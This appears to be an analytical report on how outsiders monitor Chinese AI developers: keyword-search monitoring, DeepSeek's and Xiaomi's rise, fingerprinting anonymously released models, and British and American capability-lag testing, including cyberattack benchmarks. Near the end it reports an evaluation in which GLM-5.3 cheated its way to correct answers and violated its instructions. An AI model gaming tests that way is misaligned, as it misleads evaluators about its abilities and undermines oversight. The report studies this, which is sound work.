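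Keyword searches can also miss work described in terms that are not on the list. The 2022 list includes "cyborg", "brain in a vat" and "mind uploading", but no term for large language models, although the report describes several from Baidu, Huawei and others. The search would have missed a paper or company website that used only the term "large model", which later appeared in the names of 971 tools in Trivium's data. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after the report came out, and large language models soon became the centre of the competition.

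Other terms are too broad or wrong. "Parameter", "common sense" and "imagination" must match huge numbers of irrelevant documents. The Chinese term given for "architecture search", a way of designing neural networks automatically, refers to the architecture of buildings. "Relative strength index", a measure used by stock traders, is probably on the list because it shares its initials with recursive self-improvement, the idea of AI that repeatedly improves itself. The authors called the lists a first attempt and planned to revise them with help from experts. They did not publish the number of alerts or the share that proved useful, so outsiders can't judge how well the searches worked.

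The starter list is easier to check against later events. Of Tech Buzz China's ten frontier developers, only Alibaba and Tencent were on it. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, too late to be included, but ByteDance, Xiaomi and Meituan were already large companies. The authors did not claim that their list was complete, and in 2022 few people would have expected Meituan, a food delivery company, to train leading models.

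A system that kept running might have detected some of the newcomers. DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, describes the company as "dedicated to making AGI a reality", and "AGI" is one of the search terms. But an alert would have shown only that DeepSeek existed and was ambitious. Many companies make similar claims, and a monitor has to test their models to learn which of them can do what they say.

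### The case for watching, and the objection

Hannas and colleagues give several reasons for such monitoring. China has announced that it intends to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its response to Covid-19 made them doubt that it would share information promptly after an AI accident, and they thought it unlikely to allow foreign safety inspections. They also wanted to identify transfers of American technology, help American companies compete, and look for subjects on which the two countries could cooperate. They chose China partly because projects about China were easier to fund.

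Hannas and colleagues argue that good monitoring can prevent overreaction. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. This "missile gap" did not exist, but fear of it encouraged an arms build-up. Hannas and colleagues worry that officials who take Chinese ambitions at face value could start an equally needless race in AI. They say this has nearly happened at least once, citing a private communication and giving no details.

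It is less clear whether their own system would prevent such a mistake. It searches for statements of intent, the kind of evidence an alarmed official would quote. The authors concluded from a handful of ambitious statements and joint papers that Xiamen University was returning to AGI research. To avoid another missile gap, a monitor also has to report when a much-discussed project has too few staff, too little computing power or poor results. The authors' indicators cover budgets and computing power, but they did not set a level below which they would dismiss a project.

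They also address the objection that such a system resembles espionage when a government runs it, and could help Beijing present China as a victim of foreign hostility. They reply that China has run a network to collect foreign scientific information since 1958. By their account, it employs about 100,000 people, focuses mainly on the United States and far exceeds anything the Americans do. This fairly answers a complaint from Beijing. Reading published papers also differs from stealing secrets, although the authors blurred the line a little by recommending that one analyst hold a top-secret clearance and work with the intelligence agencies.

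There is still a practical danger that China will close the sources. CSET's scholarly collection depended on CNKI, which reached American users through a single distributor in Minneapolis, and its researchers warned in a note that data might disappear. In April 2023 CNKI suspended foreign institutions' access to some of its collections, including theses and conference papers, though journal articles remained largely available. Around the same time Wind, a Chinese financial data company, stopped supplying some company records to clients abroad. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think tanks had helped to provoke the restrictions.

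Websites and newspapers can fill part of the gap that such a database leaves, and the 2025 study of Wuhan relied heavily on them and on government notices. But these sources mostly cover projects that somebody wants to advertise, so they can miss unannounced work that a thesis or a company record would reveal.

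## DeepSeek in 2025 and Xiaomi in 2026: new leaders among Chinese developers

DeepSeek was too new to appear on Georgetown's 2022 list, but by the end of 2024 it was easy to find. Even so, its R1 model caused a shock when it came out on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and it matched the best model OpenAI then sold on many tests. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, or almost $600 billion, in one day. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

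Twenty months later Xiaomi, which most people know for phones, released the world's highest-scoring open-weight model, and reporters were surprised again. DeepSeek and Xiaomi had both published a good deal about their work beforehand.

### What was public about DeepSeek

DeepSeek's owner, the Hangzhou hedge fund High-Flyer, trades shares by computer and had been buying AI chips for years. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a paper by its engineers, describes a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, told a Chinese business publication in May 2023 that he wanted to build general AI.

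In November 2023, DeepSeek released its first model, for writing code, and then a general language model. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, was so cheap to use that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent cut their prices. On 20 November 2024, DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online for anyone to try. A week later, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translated interview with Liang and, in the headline, called DeepSeek the "quiet giant" leading China's AI race. Liang said that his problem was the American ban on advanced chips and that money had never been a problem.

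DeepSeek then released V3, the model on which it built R1, on 26 December. The accompanying *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave the number of chips and the cost of the training run. The cost, under $6 million, alarmed investors a month later.

The dates suggest that the market was surprised mostly because investors had not been paying attention. DeepSeek published little of technical importance between 20 January, when it released R1, and 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell. But its audience grew that week as its app climbed to the top of Apple's American download chart. Investors had some reason to be slow, since the test results came from DeepSeek itself, other Chinese developers had made similar claims, and V3 appeared the day after Christmas. Still, anybody with enough hardware could have downloaded V3 and checked DeepSeek's results.

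It was more reasonable to be surprised by R1 itself. OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model only in September 2024 and had not explained how it trained the model. Someone who followed DeepSeek closely would have expected a reasoning model in early 2025, because the preview was already online, but could not have known how good the finished version would be.

It is harder to judge how much DeepSeek's success surprised Chinese officials. According to Singer and Sheehan, China's leaders had thought the country was trailing since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they abruptly gained confidence after R1. They invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster. But Liang had already attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1. Somebody in Beijing must have picked him before the rest of the world took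 notice, so at least part of the government already knew that the company mattered, though the leadership may still have been surprised by how well it did.

DeepSeek did not disclose how many chips it had in total, what it spent in a year or what it was training next. Those omissions led to a separate argument within days of the fall in Nvidia's shares.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's resources

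Some people concluded from V3 that a laboratory could reach the frontier for less than $6 million. Others thought that DeepSeek was hiding a huge stock of chips, possibly including some that American law barred it from buying. The two sides were mostly quoting figures that measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers | How it was obtained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 H800 chips, $5.576 million | The final training run of V3 | DeepSeek multiplied its chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour |
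| $294,000 | Turning the finished V3 base model into R1 | DeepSeek used the same method and the same rent |
| 10,000 A100 chips | High-Flyer's older cluster | High-Flyer's engineers described it in a paper |
| About 50,000 chips | Everything DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use in early 2025 | The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated it from outside |

The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, of which 2.664 million went on the main training, 119,000 on teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on the final adjustments. The total is equivalent to running 2,048 chips for about 57 days. According to the technical report, the cost excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. DeepSeek owned its chips, so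 the $2 an hour is a notional rent, and the resulting total is far below the price of buying such a cluster.

Outsiders can check whether the number of chip-hours is plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses and each token it reads. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and read 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

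Dividing the total number of operations by the chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision, or a sixth at the faster 8-bit precision that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Other developers have reported similar efficiency, so the claim is believable. The check still depends on DeepSeek having reported the amount of training data truthfully, which outsiders cannot confirm from the model alone.

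The $294,000 figure for R1 came later, in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*. It covers 147,000 chip-hours: 101,000 for an experimental version called R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating training examples. This work started from the V3 base model, so the figure covers only the last stage of building a reasoning model. Adding the V3 run brings the total to $5.87 million, which still excludes failed experiments. In material published with the paper, DeepSeek also acknowledged using A100 chips for early work on a smaller model.

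The highest estimates cover all the chips DeepSeek could use. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which would have been illegal to sell to it. SemiAnalysis, in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), also estimated about 50,000 chips, but from across Nvidia's Hopper family. It estimated that about 10,000 were H800s, about 10,000 were H100s and many of the rest were H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. SemiAnalysis follows the chip trade closely, but it did not publish the records behind its conclusions, so its estimate is much harder to check than the chip-hours for V3.

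The low and high figures can both be right. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, which is 4% of 50,000. If all 50,000 had been H800s working together without loss of efficiency, they could have finished the run in 56 hours. A developer with that much compute can try many ideas before choosing one for a full run, and the V3 figure excludes those trials.

DeepSeek published how much computing its training run used, which a monitor would need to know to check a limit on the size of a single run. It withheld how many chips it had, which the monitor would need to estimate how many experiments the company could run in the following year. The mix of chips also matters for judging export controls. Singer and Sheehan conclude that the controls of October 2022 had only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. A large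 stock of H800s and H20s would fit that explanation, while 50,000 H100s would have meant large-scale smuggling.

### Xiaomi's rise

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and reported that it scored 46.32 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests into one number. The model placed ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max but behind the best closed American models (Dotson, 2026, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*). It led Zhipu's GLM-5.3 by only about a point. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】小米(01810)發布全新MiMo-V2.6系列大模型* (2026), it ranked first among both Chinese models and open models.

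Xiaomi had already shared first place among open-weight models in April. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave its MiMo-V2.5-Pro 54 points, level with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and two ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, still called the later result "a surprising upset". Mehta (2026), in *Move over, Claude and ChatGPT*, thought readers of a phone website might be surprised that Xiaomi was developing frontier models at all.

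In December 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 was widely known, Chinese business media reported that Xiaomi was building a cluster of about 10,000 AI chips and trying to hire Luo Fuli, a DeepSeek researcher. She later joined and now leads the MiMo team. The team's first technical report, *MiMo* (May 2025), described a model with only 7 billion parameters that scored 55.4 on a mathematics competition, 4.7 points more than OpenAI's o1-mini. Xiaomi ran these tests itself, and many other companies had small models that did well at mathematics.

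The amount of training data was a better clue than the score. Xiaomi had trained this small model from scratch on 25 trillion tokens, far more than DeepSeek had used for V3. By the same rule of thumb, the training took about 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of what V3 had needed. A monitor could therefore have seen, by multiplying two numbers from the report, that Xiaomi already had serious computing power and was willing to use it. Sorting developers by the size of their models would have led the monitor to dismiss Xiaomi.

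Xiaomi released its next important model, MiMo-V2-Flash, in December 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *MiMo* entry. It had 309 billion parameters and used 15 billion of them at a time. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) gives it a score of 41 on the company's own index, while Zhipu's developers report a score of 42 for their GLM-4.7. The scores appear to come from the same version of the index, since both sources give Zhipu's later GLM-5 a score of 50. Xiaomi was therefore about one point behind one of China's best-known AI start-ups by the end of 2025. MiMo-V2-Pro followed in March 2026 and scored 49, which placed it tenth in the world.

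Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.5-Pro in April. The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks* reports that the model uses 42 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 27 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 6.8 × 10²⁴ training operations, twice as many as for V3. The computation in Xiaomi's published training runs had grown more than sixfold in less than a year.

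Xiaomi's progress was even less secret than DeepSeek's. Most of the clues were in English, on websites that specialists read every week. People probably overlooked them more because they knew Xiaomi as a maker of phones and cars than because of anything the company did to hide its work.

Index scores alone could still have misled a monitor, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives MiMo-V2.5-Pro 26 points on version 4.3 of the index, compared with 54 in April. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 46 points in the September reports but 30 on Artificial Analysis' *Xiaomi* page, presumably because that page uses another version. The raw scores would suggest that Xiaomi's best model got worse between April and September. Monitors can avoid this mistake by comparing ranks, or scores from a single version.

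Xiaomi has also published a training cost that, like DeepSeek's, could be mistaken for the total cost of training the model, because both figures omit the cost of the base model. Franzen reports that Xiaomi spent about $2.62 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. That is about nine times what DeepSeek reported for R1. In each of 30 rounds, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, for a total of about 750,000 attempts in less than six days. Xiaomi attributes 43.5% of the cost to updating the model, 43.8% to generating the attempts and 12.7% to grading them.

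### Models released without a name

On 11 March 2026, a Xiaomi model appeared under the name Hunter Alpha on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use models from many companies. For a week, outsiders could use it without knowing who had developed it. RTHK's *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the speculation that it was DeepSeek's long-awaited V4.

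Hunter Alpha's listed specifications, a trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, were much like those rumoured for DeepSeek's V4. The chatbot also described itself as a Chinese model and gave its knowledge cutoff as May 2025, the same month as DeepSeek's chatbot. But on 18 March Xiaomi's team announced that Hunter Alpha was an early version of MiMo-V2-Pro, which OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* page and a Xiaomi release note both confirm. The head of the team had helped to build DeepSeek's R1, so observers who noticed a resemblance to DeepSeek's engineering may have been right.

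Zhipu had done the same a month earlier. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, an anonymous model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 6 February and processed over 40 billion tokens on its first day. Zhipu later confirmed in its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), that the model was GLM-5. The report describes rampant speculation about the model's identity. By its preliminary count, 25% of users' guesses named Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 20% DeepSeek and 10% Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, while the rest, about 45%, correctly named GLM-5. Zhipu does not explain how it collected the guesses.

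One programmer worked out in two days that Pony Alpha was a Zhipu model. Each family of language models divides text into tokens in its own way. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) describes sending the model short strings and counting how many tokens it used for each. A string of 15 digits took nine tokens, which among the models compared matched only Zhipu's GLM-4. A row of three emoji took seven tokens, compared with nine for GLM-4, and the programmer suspected that Zhipu had updated its method for a new model. The model also identified itself as a GLM in response to some prompts.

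Zhipu also released a model anonymously in August, under the name Ox Alpha. It topped OpenRouter's charts and drew twice as much use as DeepSeek before Zhipu claimed it. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* reports that researchers had already traced it to Zhipu from its technical fingerprints.

Zhipu says it released its model anonymously to get opinions that weren't influenced by the name of a Chinese company. Developers may also gain useful data, since OpenRouter warned users of Hunter Alpha that the provider was recording what they typed and might use it to improve the model. Monitors benefit too, because they can test a model's abilities before its official launch, but they don't know who made it. In these cases, identifying the developer took days.

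Those cases were easy, however, because the developers eventually wanted the credit and Zhipu had older models for comparison. Token counts would be much less useful if a company had no earlier models or had deliberately copied another developer's way of dividing text into tokens. Hunter Alpha shows that even informed observers can credit a new leader's work to the company they were already watching.

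### How quickly a list goes out of date

At least six developers have led or shared the lead among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index since early 2025. The table gives only four dates and leaves out summer 2025, when Alibaba led, and October 2025, when MiniMax did. Its scores come from more than one version of the index.

| Date | Leading open-weight model | Developer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
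| Spring 2025 | DeepSeek V3, March update | DeepSeek | 22 |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Zhipu | 50 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Moonshot and Xiaomi | 54 |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 46 |

Xiaomi's lead over other Chinese developers did not last long either. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at most six weeks later, and Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about new models, reports a score of 55. At launch Moonshot had only promised to publish the weights, so the model still counted as closed.

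The ranking changes faster than the group of companies in it. All six developers are on Tech Buzz China's list of ten, and so is Meituan. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) describes Meituan's LongCat-2.0 as comparable to models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February. Monitors who follow only the three strongest developers will often be watching the wrong companies, while a change of leader causes little trouble for those who follow all ten.

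New developers still appear. Xiaohongshu, a social media company whose app is known abroad as RedNote, released its first large language model, dots.llm1, in June 2025. The company trained the 142-billion-parameter model from scratch. Xiaohongshu has not reached the top group, but in June 2025 it looked at least as promising as Xiaomi, whose largest published model, released a month earlier, had 7 billion parameters.

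DeepSeek took about 14 months to go from its first model to R1, and Xiaomi took less than a year to go from its first MiMo report to a share of first place. A monitor who revises a list of developers once a year will add a newcomer six months late on average, assuming that newcomers appear evenly through the year. By then a company like Xiaomi would be halfway to a share of first place. Reviewing the list every three months would reduce the average delay to about six weeks. The list would also need a low bar for inclusion, because the evidence on Xiaomi in May 2025 was one small model and an unusually large amount of training data.

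The reasons for putting a company on the list can also go out of date. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Gordon that this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022, when the American export controls began. If the claim is true, a monitor who tracked only companies with a good supply of Nvidia chips would have missed LongCat-2.0.

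Even a complete list of developers would not show how good the next model will be. Moonshot was on every serious list, and people who track new models had been expecting a major release from the company for days before it released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Yet Gordon reports that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had thought a Chinese model this close to the best American ones was at least six months away. Zhipu's shares, which had risen more than elevenfold since the company went public, fell 40% in two days.

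## British and American tests of Chinese models

After finding a developer, monitors still have to determine what its models can do. CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British testing bodies, test some of the strongest models released by Chinese developers, most of which are open-weight.

British and American testers often express their results as a capability lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a leading model and appearing in the tested model. Their estimates for Chinese models released in 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months, and much of that variation comes from the choice of tests.

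### How test scores become months

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes in detail how it tested a model that Zhipu released in June. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on rented servers instead of using Zhipu's own service, which might have given different results. To check their set-up, they reproduced Zhipu's published scores on two tests.

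Small choices in how a test is run can still change the result. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu recommends, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also ran three American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide their capabilities. Few outside researchers get that kind of access, so the tests of Chinese models are easier for outsiders to repeat than the tests of American ones.

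CAISI combines the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the models take the place of students. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model gets the question right is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI reports the abilities on a scale where a model's odds of success are ten times higher for every 400 points.

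DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, scored 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

The last step is to find an American model of similar ability and look up its release date. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months. GPT-5.5's score does not affect this step, because V4 Pro would still have matched GPT-5 even if GPT-5.5 had been twice as good.

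Random error in V4 Pro's score makes little difference to the result. CAISI gives a margin of 28 points either way. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about six months after GPT-5, scored 999. If GPT-5 scored about 800, American models gained roughly 33 points a month over that period, so 28 points represent less than a month of progress.

### DeepSeek's scores and CAISI's

DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller lag. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science test and did not accuse it of fabricating any results. The two organisations mostly used different tests. CAISI used nine, in five fields, and says it chose them before seeing the results.

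| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
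| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests. It fell far behind on cybersecurity, abstract reasoning and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Anyone could therefore present V4 Pro as nearly level with the best American models, or far behind them, by choosing which of these nine results to report.

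The measured gap also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gives each field the same weight, so the three mathematics tests together count as much as the single cybersecurity test. A simple average of the nine differences puts V4 Pro 14 percentage points behind GPT-5.5, while averaging within each field first puts it 20 points behind. CAISI's statistical model is more sophisticated than either average, but it also weights the fields equally. The single tests for cybersecurity and abstract reasoning therefore carry about two-fifths of the total weight, and CAISI estimated the cybersecurity score from a sample of the tasks.

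Equal weights are still defensible. The mathematics scores are all close to 100%, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher, and counting each mathematics test as heavily as the cybersecurity test would have hidden a real difference.

CAISI's chart also shows American models widening their lead over Chinese ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts it with the Artificial Analysis index, which shows a fairly steady gap, and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The suspicion is reasonable because CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China. But CAISI published its scores and an outline of its method, and DeepSeek's weights are public, so other researchers can repeat most of the tests on V4 Pro.

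The gap in points can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. If American models gained 30 points a month one year and 60 a month the next, and Chinese models followed the same path eight months later, the gap would grow from 240 points to 480 while the lag stayed at eight months. This could explain why CAISI draws diverging lines but still describes the American lead as typically about eight months. It doesn't explain why Artificial Analysis found a steadier gap, which probably has more to do with the tests in its index.

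In its GLM-5.2 report two months later, CAISI judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. That implies a lag of about six months, which appears to show China catching up. But on seven of the eight tests that both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro took, their scores were within about two percentage points of each other. GLM-5.2 had a clear lead only in cybersecurity, by 39% to 32%.

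CAISI had also changed its tests. The GLM-5.2 report has no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and it adds a second cybersecurity test. Some of the improvement from eight months to six may come from the change in tests. Keeping the tests fixed would avoid this problem, but developers learn to do well on old tests, and the easier ones stop showing differences between good models.

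### Estimates for cyberattacks

UK AISI has focused its public comparison on cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A lag gives the people who defend computer networks time to prepare, because they may be able to use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar.

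UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks for a technically minded beginner to tasks that need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

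The second test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for cyberattacks even when it was released. V4 Pro's lag on this test must therefore have been more than seven months, which is outside the range in UK AISI's summary.

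The evidence that the gap has narrowed is fairly thin. The 2026 range covers two models, and the 2025 range comes from internal evaluations that outsiders can't examine. UK AISI regards the network simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Still, CAISI's separate tests also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that a senior UK AISI official gave a similar estimate of five to seven months in early June, before GLM-5.2 came out.

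The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's launch. UK AISI expected Moonshot to publish the weights at the end of that month. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, and Kimi K3 scored well below them but above GLM-5.2.

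The American scores used for comparison rose within weeks. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, completed on 8 July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the highest ExploitBench score, 57.2%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The American average in the Kimi K3 assessment was 19 points higher than Mythos Preview's score, so the institutes must have included stronger models or changed the way they ran the test. Kimi K3 could therefore have improved greatly on GLM-5.2 and still looked weak beside the American models in its assessment.

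Zhipu released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. On 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work at Anthropic, which had introduced Mythos Preview in April and restricted access to it because it could carry out cyberattacks. Their own tests put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview.

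Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce that difference. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed all of them. These results suggest that GLM-5.3 trails Mythos Preview by only about four months, even though Mythos Preview was one of the two models that had made the largest jumps in cyber ability UK AISI had seen.

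Anthropic sells closed models, competes with Zhipu and favours caution about releasing weights, so somebody else needs to check its results. An outside evaluation by the security company Irregular complicates Anthropic's results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks but violated its instructions in separate evaluations. Counting only correct answers on an ordinary test would give such a model too much credit, but a model that ignores its instructions is not reassuring in an assessment of danger.

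The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, concluded from the findings on GLM-5.3 that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. That conclusion is reasonable for cyberattacks, although UK AISI had already reported a four-month lag on short tasks for an earlier model. The GLM-5.3 results do not show that Chinese developers have closed the gap in abstract reasoning or software engineering, where CAISI had found large differences.

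### Why the estimates differ

| Chinese model | Who tested it, and on what | Closest American model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, on benchmarks it chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, on five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, on short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, on four fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
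| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, on short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, on a simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, on building attacks | Mythos Preview | About 4 months |

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag differ partly because some tests use public questions and others use private ones. In Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment puts Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese developers may be training their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps unintentionally. Published questions end up on websites that developers collect as training data, and a team under pressure to beat its competitors will naturally work on the tests that customers look up. Artificial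 Analysis, which the article says relies on public benchmarks, put GLM-5.2 level with a Western model about four months older.

CAISI's results only partly support this explanation. Two of the nine tests it gave V4 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, used questions that were not public, and the model did badly on both. But its worst result relative to GPT-5.5 came on CTF-Archive, a public cybersecurity test. Chinese developers may have put less effort into cybersecurity than into mathematics. Private tests can also be harder or more unusual than public ones, so a low score on a private test does not prove that the developer trained on the public ones.

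The lag also depends on which American models are counted. CAISI compared V4 Pro with publicly available models, but American developers usually finish a model some time before releasing it. If the lag were measured from the day a capability first existed inside an American company, it would be longer than any figure in the table. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected users, and in CAISI's July results the generally available Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored well below it on ExploitBench. Counting only American models that anyone could buy would therefore date that ability later and shorten GLM-5.3's lag.

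V4 Pro's lower price could shorten the lag further. UK AISI gave every model the same token limit, and a full run of its network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 but only $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run the Chinese model about 70 times for the price of running the American one once. The extra runs would help only if V4 Pro's failures are partly due to chance, and not if it is unable to carry out one of the steps.

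Because of these differences, a lag in months is useful only if the report of it also identifies the test used. Before a treaty could use "eight months behind" or "four months behind" as a threshold, negotiators would have to agree on which tasks to use, who would keep them secret and which American models to compare against.

### More releases than assessments

Between April and September 2026, Chinese developers launched at least eight models that led their field or came close: DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The two institutes published assessments of at least four of them, from three of the five developers. CAISI also used Kimi K2.6 for comparison in its security tests of GLM-5.2.

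Four assessments between May and mid-September amount to about ten a year. If each of China's ten frontier developers released an important model every two or three months, together they would release 40 to 60 a year. The institutes would have to work about five times as fast to test them all, and they also have American models to examine.

British and American testers can estimate how far behind China is by testing only its best model. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because they looked likely to lead open-weight models in cyber ability. Public rankings can help with the choice, but they measure general ability, and a model that does not stand out overall may be the best at something dangerous. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored almost the same on most of CAISI's tests, but not on cybersecurity. Monitoring a ban on a particular ability would therefore require testing far more models than monitoring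 how far behind China is.

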